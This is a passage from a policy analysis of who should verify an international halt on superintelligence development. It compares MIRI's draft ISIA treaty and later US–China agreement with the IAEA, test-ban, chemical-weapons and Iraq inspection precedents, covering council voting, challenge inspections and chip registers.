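The five great powers with permanent seats would have no veto. The council would take most decisions by a majority of eight of its 15 votes, including whether to order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Ten members would make a quorum, and appointing or recalling the Director-General would take a two-thirds majority, or ten votes. The ten elected members could therefore choose the head of the agency against the wishes of all five permanent members.

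If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that states must register, or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council would first look for consensus, and vote if it had found none after 24 hours.

If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. As a last resort, a party with credible evidence could take such action on its own, and the council would review it afterwards. The IAEA's Statute has no comparable provision.

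### From fifteen votes to two vetoes

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published the agreement whose chip register and training limits are described in earlier sections. It keeps the emergency powers, challenge inspections and Protective Actions, but changes who governs the agency.

| | ISIA treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 5 permanent and 10 elected members | The United States and China, at first |
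| Council decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Body in which all parties vote | Yes | No |
| Technical body | Runs the inspections | Coordinates the parties' inspections, subject to either council member's veto |
| Regular budget | All parties pay | Council members pay |
| Amendments | Adopted if no party objects | Adopted by council consensus |

The technical body is now called the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). It would still set standards, keep the registers and propose changes to the limits, but the parties would carry out inspections with their own staff and intelligence services. Under the ISIA treaty, the agency would review the plans for any training run large enough to need approval, and the run would count as approved after thirty days without a response unless the agency asked for more time. Under the November agreement, an American and a Chinese inspector would both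 have to be at the site and approve such a run in writing.

Scher and colleagues propose a new council partly because no agreement could work without the United States and China, and powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests. A small council can also change the rules faster. They propose inspectors because of mistrust, and expect the US and Chinese governments to insist on doing their own analysis. Each would therefore run its own verification effort, and the CTB would have to pass everything it learned to both. Scher and colleagues decided against giving the CTB its own intelligence service, which would be unprecedented and, they think, unnecessary, since states already have strong reasons to watch for superintelligence projects.

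A companion essay, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers' alliance with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. MIRI considers non-proliferation an incomplete comparison because it keeps a technology out of the wrong hands, whereas a halt would stop everyone, including superpowers, from developing superintelligence. MIRI concedes that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. They also depend on members seeing the same threat, and Washington and Beijing did not share a view of the threat in 2026.

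The November agreement is closer to START than to the IAEA. If negotiators adopted it, American and Chinese officials would do the most sensitive inspecting in each other's countries, and the choice between the IAEA and a new agency would matter less. It would mainly decide who kept the registers and ran the technical office. (Scher and colleagues write that their council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". They must mean the IAEA's Board, but that has 35 members and no vetoes.)

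### Earlier and looser proposals

An early proposed treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP but would not itself create an agency. It would oblige the parties to negotiate in good faith to create one. Until they succeeded, they would police themselves, report suspected violations to the Security Council and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. The NPT contains a similar promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, which has not led to disarmament in more than fifty years.

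The future agency Miotti proposes would both verify and adjust the limits. It would also study highly powerful AI, and could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that human-level AI and superintelligence could be built safely. Researching the technology it polices would give the agency a conflict of interest rather like the IAEA's.

In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two co-authors proposed an International AI Safety Commission to oversee AI worldwide, alongside a joint research laboratory and a tribunal. The commission would come in the plan's second phase. In the first phase, independent national agencies, corporate oversight and an international treaty would prevent superintelligence, according to *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay that tests the plan against Chinese politics. The essay calls the plan's logic clear-headed but says the plan mostly leaves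 out the messier problems of enforcement and political incentives.

Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compared in their March 2025 review would move the most dangerous work into one place. Bilge's treaty would send all training above 10^23 FLOP to a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and forbid anything above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, even there. Another plan, by Miotti and Wasil, would have a "Multinational AGI Consortium" build the models above 10^24 FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would set the limits by risk instead of compute, with a joint laboratory for models above a "tolerable" level and a ban above an "unacceptable" one. A joint laboratory might make a ban easier to accept, because every member would share in the laboratory's output. But the laboratory would keep advancing the technology that a halt is meant to stop, and the agency would have to inspect a sister institution.

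### What the drafts say about using an existing body

Of these treaty texts, only the ISIA treaty directly explains why it creates a new agency. A footnote to *Article III* notes that the NPT could give its verification to the IAEA, which already existed. For AI, "no such international body exists yet", so the treaty has to create one.

The footnote assumes that the verifier must be a body for AI. It does not consider whether the IAEA could take on data centres, and does not criticize the IAEA's Statute, Board or staff. The November agreement repeatedly cites the IAEA as a precedent, for example for its cameras and confidentiality rules, but does not discuss whether to use the agency itself. Miotti's treaty simply calls for an agency, after noting that Guterres had supported an organization similar to the IAEA.

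Scholefield and colleagues propose a network of existing national AI safety institutes with the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. They say this would combine measures that states could adopt immediately with a structure that could adapt to new research. Membership is the drawback for a halt, because their list of places with such institutes includes Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, but not China.

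The drafts do not make the case against the IAEA, so anyone who wants a dedicated agency has to argue for it from what they contain.

### The case for a dedicated agency

A new treaty could set out the inspectors' work specifically for AI, as both MIRI drafts do for chip factories, data centres and research. A state caught with a hidden training run could not then object that the inspectors' main job was to monitor uranium. It might still dispute the treaty's definitions. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude harmless software such as spellcheckers.

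The founders could also limit membership and votes to states that accept the halt. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could make a halt effective without every country taking part. At the IAEA, by contrast, governments outside the halt would vote on the halt's budget and judge whether its parties were complying.

Neither MIRI draft gives council seats to the states that control the chip supply. The ISIA treaty copies the permanent membership of the Security Council, so Britain and France would always have a vote on inspections, while the Netherlands and South Korea would have to win election. The November agreement starts with two members. Scher and colleagues hope Taiwan, the home of TSMC, will declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it does for nuclear safeguards. A founding treaty could award seats by computing capacity or position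 in the supply chain, as the IAEA's Statute does for atomic energy, but nobody has yet drafted such a treaty.

Negotiators could also write voting rules suited to fast-moving cases. Both MIRI drafts model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. MIRI's drafts instead require a vote to approve an inspection, and the accused state takes part if it has a seat. The convention's rule would suit a halt better, although no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

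The agency would hire technical staff from the start instead of adding them to a nuclear inspectorate, but its research division would also include a representative from each party. In both drafts, that division decides which research to ban, so government representatives would help make a judgement that the IAEA would leave to staff who take no instructions from any state.

The most practical advantage is probably that limits can change without ratification. The Director-General could lower a training limit on the day somebody discovered a much more efficient way to train. This power comes from the treaty, however, and doesn't require a new agency. A halt treaty that named the IAEA could let the IAEA's Board adjust the limits, but the Board would include states that had never joined the halt.

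In the November agreement, the two vetoes weaken this advantage. Scher and colleagues point out that short-lived political pressure cannot relax the limits, since both members would have to agree. But both would also have to agree to tighten them. If the Director-General lowers the limit on new models and China objects, the old limit returns within thirty days. If research continues to cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, the halt weakens every year that the two members disagree, even though the written limit stays the same. A majority vote would be safer here.

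### Objections to a new agency

Scher and colleagues propose reaching the agreement in stages, to address the problem that a new agency would start with no inspectors and no tested procedures. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and domestic tracking of chips. Next, they would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential data on their most important AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. In the third stage, they would test verification methods together while negotiating the limits. By the time the agreement took effect, governments would have trained personnel, prepared buildings for relocated chips and installed some of the cameras.

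This answer works well if the two governments follow the route, but poorly if they sign after a sudden catastrophe. They have barely started on the route. The hotline they agreed on in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, and their November talks in Shenzhen produced nothing further. The agreement would also require a great deal of work on its first day, when inspectors would go to every major data centre to prevent anyone from removing chips. An advantage of the two-power design is that American and Chinese officials could do some of that work without waiting for international staff.

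Both a new agency and the IAEA route would need a halt treaty, which sceptical legislatures, including the US Senate, would have to approve. The IAEA route might also need an amendment to the agency's Statute. Scher and colleagues call their text an "agreement" where the earlier draft said "treaty". American presidents can conclude some international agreements without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with the 2015 Iran deal, but his successor abandoned that deal three years later. A halt that might have to last for decades needs a firmer basis. Each party must also punish banned research, which requires domestic laws that a president cannot pass alone.

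The number of ratifications needed for a treaty to enter into force depends on the kind of treaty. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, needed two. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a global treaty, needed 65. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, needs 44 particular states, and some of them have still not ratified it. Neither MIRI draft contains an article on entry into force, so negotiators would have to choose the requirement. A treaty between the United States and China could start quickly and admit others later. But it would depend on the Netherlands and Taiwan from the start, because a factory outside the agreement could go on producing chips that nobody tracked.

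Legitimacy is a harder problem, at least for the November agreement. The United States and China could agree between themselves to amend it for everyone. Other parties could recommend changes, which the council would consider but need not adopt. If the Netherlands joined and disliked an amendment, it could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions.

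The United States and China could also exempt themselves from the training limit. The CTB may authorize training above the limit for activities that the Director-General considers safe, and the two countries appoint the Director-General. If they agreed that a large joint project was safe, no other party could stop it. Under the ISIA treaty, such an exception would need ten of the council's 15 votes. Many countries have objected for decades to the unequal duties in the NPT, and they would see a similar inequality in the CTB's exception.

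Scher and colleagues respond that the United States and China will have outsized influence whatever the rules are, that the council can expand, and that it may invite other parties to its discussions. They expect most states to join once they understand the danger, with help from security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. This explains why the two countries might sign and how they could bring others in, but it gives less reason to think the others would regard the agency as theirs. The agency needs their goodwill because it depends on informants and customs officers in many countries.

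The last common objection is duplication. A new agency would need its own satellite analysts, camera technicians and lawyers, which the IAEA already has. Some of this would be wasteful, though the two agencies could share training or buy the same seals. Scher and colleagues consider some duplication desirable. In their design, the CTB, the United States and China all examine the same evidence, so that a mistake or cover-up by one would not necessarily mislead the others.

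### One suspected data centre, three sets of rules

Suppose an engineer tells American officials that a warehouse in China holds 1,000 H100 chips that are missing from the register. On the assumptions used earlier, the chips could train a forbidden new model in 11.7 days.

Under the IAEA rules that apply to China today, the agency could not pursue the case, because China chooses which facilities to offer for inspection and the chips are not nuclear material. A fairer comparison assumes that a halt treaty has named the IAEA as its verifier, settled the agency's legal authority and bound China to the kind of agreement that states without nuclear weapons sign.

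| | ISIA treaty | November agreement | IAEA rules, extended to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask for an inspection | Any party | Any party | The IAEA's Director General |
| Who decides | Majority of the 15-member council | The United States and China together | China, and if it refuses, the Board by simple majority |
| Can China block the decision alone? | No | Yes | No, but it can go on refusing |
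| Deadline for access | 24 hours after the decision | 24 hours after the decision | Set case by case |
| Where a violation leads | Council penalties, then Protective Actions | The same, if China accepts the finding | The Security Council, where China has a veto |

Under the ISIA treaty, the United States could first ask China for an explanation, which would be due within five days. If the answer was unconvincing, the council would have a day to seek consensus before it voted, and China would have another day to open the warehouse. During that day, officials could watch the building and search vehicles leaving it. The process would take about a week. The United States could also request an inspection immediately.

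The vote would depend on the elected members. If Britain and France sided with the United States, and Russia with China, the United States would need five of the ten elected members to reach eight votes. If the warehouse were in Texas and China made the accusation, China would need six of them.

Both MIRI drafts would give China one more way to delay an inspection, because they require the accused state and its accuser to approve the individual inspectors. The agency would prepare lists of acceptable names in advance, but a government that wanted to stall could object to the list.

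Under the November agreement, China could vote no. It could also block any formal finding against itself, as the United States could if the warehouse were in Texas. The United States would still have its own intelligence and everything the CTB had collected, and it would probably treat the refusal as evidence. It could impose sanctions, appeal to the Security Council or, as a last resort, take Protective Actions without the council's permission. Parties are asked not to treat measured actions of this kind as provocations, but it is hard to imagine China taking that view of an American strike on a Chinese warehouse.

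At the IAEA, the United States would pass its information to the secretariat, which would question China. The Additional Protocol would add little, because away from declared sites it mainly lets inspectors take environmental samples, which cannot detect chips. The Director General would therefore have to request a special inspection. If China refused, a majority of the Board could declare access essential and urgent, then find China in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. In North Korea's case in 1993, 51 days passed between the request on 9 February and the report on 1 April. In that time the 1,000 chips could finish four forbidden training runs.

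Negotiators could give the IAEA faster rules, so the delay is not an argument against the IAEA itself. None of the three procedures could force the warehouse open if China was determined to keep it shut. The ISIA treaty would at least produce a vote within days that China could lose, giving other governments an official decision to act on. China and the United States would find this voting provision the hardest to accept.

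The order changes if the warehouse is in Brazil. The United States and China could then approve an inspection under the November agreement in a single conversation, and Brazil would have no vote.

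## Earlier choices between existing and new bodies, and mixed arrangements

In the 1990s, states had to choose who would verify Iraq's disarmament, the ban on chemical weapons and the ban on nuclear tests. They gave the IAEA some of the work in Iraq but none in the other two cases. The decision on tests is the most surprising, because the subject was nuclear and the IAEA had asked for the job.

### The nuclear test ban

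Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva from January 1994 to the summer of 1996. From the start, they considered having either the IAEA or a separate organization verify it, according to *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report by ACRONYM, a British disarmament group that followed the talks. Sweden, Egypt and Brazil campaigned for the IAEA, the United States and China strongly opposed choosing it, and most other governments were undecided. The IAEA presented its case four times, three in 1994 and the last in December 1995.

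Patricia Lewis, who with Yasmin Afina rejected the nuclear model for AI in 2023, had earlier assessed the IAEA's bid to monitor a nuclear test ban, in a chapter of Arnett's *Implementing the Comprehensive Test Ban* (1994). She found no serious legal obstacle, since monitoring a ban was in line with the objectives of the IAEA's Statute. The agency also had a headquarters, laboratories, and experience with inspections and airborne radioactivity. But the main evidence of an underground explosion is seismic, and the agency's seismic work consisted largely of helping to choose safe sites for nuclear facilities around the Mediterranean. Lewis also noted that some countries on the IAEA's Board might not join the ban, and that most of those that joined would have no seat on the Board.

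A group of scientists attached to the Geneva talks already had the missing expertise. It was testing a worldwide seismic network that sent its data to a centre in Virginia. ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) reports that 37 primary and 75 auxiliary stations were taking part by August 1995. A new organization could therefore start with a network that was already running.

Supporters of giving the test-ban treaty to the IAEA argued mainly that it would be cheaper and more convenient. Australia suggested a small separate organization in Vienna, which could get much of the same savings and convenience by contracting out some technical and administrative work to the IAEA. In July 1996 a two-day inspection visit examined whether the new body could move into the Vienna International Centre, where the IAEA has its headquarters, according to the United Nations' *Vienna International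 Centre Being Considered as Headquarters for Comprehensive Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996). The final treaty is close to Australia's idea. It establishes the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) as "an independent body" in Vienna and directs it to save money and use existing expertise by cooperating with organizations such as the IAEA.

Control of the new organization seems to have mattered to the negotiators at least as much as seismology. One proposal would have given seats on its Executive Council to parties that sat on the IAEA's Board. Countries with little nuclear industry objected that this would discourage states from giving up nuclear power and put "the foxes in charge of the henhouse". A later draft based some seats on nuclear capabilities as determined by the IAEA, but the chairman removed the agency's name after Pakistan protested. The negotiators settled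 on 51 seats divided among six regions, under a formula that favours countries with monitoring stations, relevant expertise or large contributions.

They then argued about how many of the 51 members must approve an on-site inspection. The United States wanted a simple majority. China feared that the United States and its allies would outnumber it, and asked for two-thirds, or 34 votes. Johnson (2009) recounts in *Unfinished Business* that China threatened not to sign, and that the two countries compromised on 30 votes, the only substantive change to the chairman's text of 28 June. If negotiators had given the job to the IAEA, China would have been bargaining over a Board that already had its own members and voting rules.

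The new organization's treaty is still not in force. All 44 listed states must ratify it, and NTI's *Nuclear Testing* names eight that have not, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A Canadian government summary, *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban-Treaty Organization (CTBTO)*, explains that provisional institutions have stood in since late 1996. They detect tests well. Twenty stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, when the network was only about 60% complete. But nobody can order an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. A halt agency in the same position could study satellite images and keep a register of the chips that states chose to declare, but it could not enter a data centre.

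### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created its own inspectorate, the OPCW. No worldwide agency inspected chemical plants, and the IAEA's Statute gave it no authority over them, so lack of expertise probably ruled out existing bodies before anyone had to argue about votes or money. The task was also very large. Lewis counted nearly 6,000 sites that the OPCW might have to inspect, more than 5,000 of them ordinary chemical plants.

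The IAEA influenced the OPCW's design, partly as a warning. Johnson describes how, after the discoveries in Iraq in 1991 and 1992, most governments wanted the OPCW to have the right to inspect undeclared sites at short notice. They wrote that right into the chemical treaty four years before the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol. It is easier to include such a right in a treaty that nobody has signed yet than to add it to more than a hundred existing agreements.

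The convention also reserves some seats on the OPCW's council for the countries with the most significant chemical industries in each region. A halt treaty could do the same for countries that make chips, but neither MIRI draft does.

The OPCW's preparatory commission had 78 staff from 34 countries by the end of 1993, but Lewis reports that the search for offices and the need to balance nationalities slowed it down. Taiwan has a large chemical industry but is not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the UN does not treat it as a state. A halt agency with the same membership rule would leave out Taiwan, where TSMC is based, whereas IAEA inspectors can visit it.

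By 1994 the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provided for its own agency, the OPCW, had made a separate test-ban organization easier to imagine. Many of the same delegations negotiated both treaties, and Australia borrowed much of the OPCW's structure for its draft test-ban treaty.

### Iraq after 1991

Iraq had no say in who inspected it. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 687 by 12 votes to 1, with two abstentions. The resolution gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA and created UNSCOM to inspect for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles with a range of more than 150 km.

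The division follows expertise. The IAEA knew about uranium and could start within weeks, while the UN had no standing team for nerve gas or missiles. Cost and membership hardly mattered, because the Council could order a defeated country to comply without anyone ratifying a treaty. The Council also had UNSCOM assist the IAEA and let it choose undeclared sites for the IAEA to visit, so the IAEA did not fully control even the nuclear work.

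The legal method may be the most useful part of this precedent for a halt. The Security Council could create an AI commission with a single resolution if it judged superintelligence a threat to international peace. The resolution would need nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. It could bind every UN member, including countries that had never signed a halt. If the resolution set no end date, the commission would be hard to abolish, since any permanent member could veto its closure.

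The United States and China would both have to want such a commission, and either could later veto any action against itself. Inspectors had broad rights in Iraq because the Security Council could threaten to punish it, and Iraq had no veto.

### How far the reasons apply to AI

The IAEA's expertise is a weaker reason to have it verify a halt than it was to have it verify the test ban. In 1994 the agency could at least offer laboratories able to identify radioactive particles. For a halt it could offer people who are good at counting and sealing, but few who can analyse a training run. The closest equivalent to the seismologists' network is the group of national institutes that test AI models, above all those in Britain and the United States. If these institutes build a working verification system before governments sign an agreement, negotiators will probably want to keep it, as the test-ban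 negotiators kept the seismic stations.

Of these reasons, control applies most directly to a halt on superintelligence. The two governments that opposed the IAEA's bid are the two that a halt needs most, and the inspections would cover their most valuable industry. Their views may have changed since the 1990s. The United States now uses the IAEA's Board to put pressure on Iran, but that gives it a reason to value the Board as a judge of other countries, not to accept the Board as a judge of the United States.

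States also disagreed about who should interpret the test-ban data. The United States wanted the international data centre to process the data and pass it to governments to analyse. Most delegations objected that few countries could do the analysis, and Germany was the first Western ally to say so openly. Under the compromise, the centre screens the data by agreed standards and gives technical help to states that ask for it. Under a halt on superintelligence, even fewer countries could do the analysis, because hardly any government outside the United States and China could interpret the logs from a large computing cluster.

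An older Swedish draft, from 1983, went further in the American direction. Each state would have monitored the ban by its own means, and an accused state could have refused an inspection. Lewis thought this would leave countries without satellites dependent on those that had them, and that a charge of falsified data would be hard to disprove. Her objections also apply to MIRI's November agreement, in which the parties' own inspectors and intelligence services do most of the verification.

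Using the IAEA would have cost less, but it was still not chosen. Cost should matter even less for AI, because inspections would be cheap compared with the industry they restrict, and a new agency could share a building with an existing one.

India, Pakistan and Israel, the three states outside the NPT whose signatures mattered most in Geneva, all belonged to the IAEA, so membership was not the agency's problem there. Its nearly universal membership and its access to Taiwan would also help it with a halt. But Pakistan's protest shows that a member state may still not want an organization's judgement written into a new treaty.

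### Combining the IAEA with a new agency

The test ban and Iraq both ended in mixed arrangements, and a halt could too. There are at least four versions.

| Arrangement | Legal step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New agency borrows IAEA staff, training and procedures | Halt treaty, plus a staff-loan agreement | The IAEA has few computing specialists to lend |
| IAEA verifies until a new agency is ready | Transitional clause in the halt treaty, the Board's consent and temporary inspection agreements | The IAEA's authority over AI is open to challenge |
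| Separate agency cooperates with the IAEA | Halt treaty, plus an agreement that both organizations approve | Confidentiality rules limit what they can share |
| IAEA counts hardware and a new agency checks computing | Halt treaty that assigns both tasks, plus the Board's consent | Neither agency sees all the evidence |

A new agency could copy the IAEA's published procedures without permission, but borrowing its staff would be more complicated. IAEA staff may not take instructions from outside the organisation, so an inspector on loan would need leave from the IAEA and a contract with the new agency. The loans would also take experienced people away from nuclear inspections when the IAEA is short of money. Lewis advises inspectors to work or train together often, because an inspection is tense even among colleagues who know each other. Nuclear inspectors and chip engineers would therefore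 need to practise as a team before their first visit to a data centre, so loans of a few weeks would be nearly useless.

The interim arrangement is particularly well suited to monitoring chips that have been switched off. MIRI's drafts require operators to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify. An idle chip in a sealed room resembles a can of plutonium much more than a working chip does, so the IAEA could monitor it with the seals and cameras it already uses. A halt could begin with most of the doubtful chips switched off and under IAEA seal, while the new agency hired people who could check the rest. This would be expensive for the owners, who would want their chips back.

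The legal doubt about the Statute would remain, though it might not block a short assignment that few objected to. The greater danger is that the interim arrangement never ends, since the test ban's provisional institutions are now thirty years old. An expiry date would put pressure on governments to finish the new agency, but if they missed it, the halt would have no verifier. The test ban's signatories avoided the problem by setting up their own preparatory commission within months, which could begin work without any ratifications.

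A separate agency with a cooperation agreement has the clearest precedent, since the test-ban treaty provides for one. Article XVI of the IAEA Statute lets the Board, with the General Conference's approval, make such agreements with organizations whose work is related to the IAEA's. An agreement to share training or satellite analysis would probably qualify. Sharing inspection findings would be harder. If a nuclear inspector at a reactor noticed a hall full of undeclared AI chips next door, the IAEA's confidentiality rules could prevent the inspector from telling the halt agency. Each state would therefore have to agree in advance to let the two agencies exchange what they find. Some would refuse, because every nuclear visit would then also be an AI inspection.

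Dividing the work between two agencies was mostly efficient in Iraq, because centrifuges and shells full of nerve gas are usually kept in different buildings. In a data centre, both agencies would be inspecting the same racks. The IAEA might report ten small clusters while the new agency saw unexplained network traffic between them, and only someone with both reports would recognize a single large cluster. One agency would have to lead and send the other where it was needed, somewhat as UNSCOM chose sites for the IAEA. The IAEA would then be a contractor, and it would still need a legal basis for counting equipment unrelated to atomic energy. If it kept to what its Statute clearly allows, it would inspect only the reactors that supply some data centres with electricity.

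### Other existing organizations

Afina and Lewis suggested in 2023 that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) could take on AI, because it combines technical standards with binding radio regulations that its members revise regularly. The agency they had in mind, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would gather evidence, help negotiators and carry out long-term research, but they did not mean it to verify a ban.

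The ITU has experience with one thing a halt would need, an international register. It records the radio frequencies that countries use and the orbits they claim for satellites, and it relies on governments to report truthfully. Some have reserved places in orbit by registering satellites they never launched. If a register of AI chips were kept in the same way, governments could report false information or leave chips out.

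The UN's newer AI bodies are even further from verification. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought governments, companies, academics and campaigners to Geneva for two days in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). A scientific panel published its first assessment of AI the same month. Such a panel could advise a halt agency on where to set the training limit. But its members write about AI in general, mostly from published evidence, so they lose little if a company declines to talk to them. An inspector has to make a finding about a particular country using information the country would rather keep secret, so a government that welcomes the panel's advice may still refuse inspection.

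In July 2026 Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, proposed a small, permanent UN unit for evaluating models, built from existing UN resources such as its International Computing Centre. Companies would extend their voluntary testing agreements with Britain and the United States to include the unit. He argues that this would be enough to begin, without a new agency at first. He is encouraged by the IAEA's origins, because in 1953 Washington and Moscow seemed equally unlikely to accept international inspectors. But the agency they founded mostly inspected other countries, which weakens the comparison. His unit also could not verify a halt, because a company planning a forbidden training run would not submit the model. It would instead be useful for training people, as the seismic trials were before the test ban.

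The OPCW's short-notice inspections and long experience with private industry would seem useful for verifying a halt, but its convention covers only chemicals. The convention is also harder to change than the IAEA's Statute, because a single party can block an amendment by voting against it.

Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, wrote *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Time, September 2026) with Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Nuclear inspectors check whether governments' declarations are true, while the WHO depends largely on governments to report outbreaks and cannot send a team into a country that refuses one. A halt would need powers closer to those of nuclear inspectors.

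### Whether to settle the function first

An October 2026 article in IPS Journal argues that governments should agree on the tasks of an international AI body before they discuss institutions, and then provide the experts and money those tasks require. Its author is a former chief of staff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. The article says that governments in past crises did not wait for the ideal institution, and cites the founding of the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and of the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, in 1989. It also suggests adding registries of risks and an emergency mechanism to what Finland and Norway proposed in September.

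Verifying a halt would include counting chips, analysing computation, interviewing researchers and ruling on violations. Listing these tasks before choosing an agency would help negotiators, because the IAEA is not equally suited to all of them. It has a fair claim to counting chips but almost none to interviewing researchers.

The examples are less helpful, because neither the energy agency nor the task force sends inspectors into buildings that a government wants to keep closed. The OECD's agreement on a minimum corporate tax, also praised as an example, unravelled after Trump withdrew the United States from it. Governments can quickly leave a body that was set up fast and has few binding duties.

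A rule from the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention could be worth copying. The convention's members approve reports on each country by "consensus minus one", so a country cannot block a report on itself. In MIRI's November agreement, the same rule would stop China and the United States from vetoing findings against themselves. But because the council has only two members, either could then make a finding against the other on its own, so the council would need more members before adopting the rule.

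The article also discusses who would represent each country. Banking supervisors can work together in the Basel Committee because they have similar jobs at home. Few countries, however, have an AI ministry, and none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies. The delegates to a halt agency might be diplomats, intelligence officers or trade officials, and they would not all want the same things from an inspection.

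The test-ban talks suggest that questions about what a verification body does are hard to keep separate for long from questions about how it is governed. By October 1995 negotiators had agreed on the 50 primary seismic stations that would detect explosions, but they kept arguing about seats and votes until the following summer.
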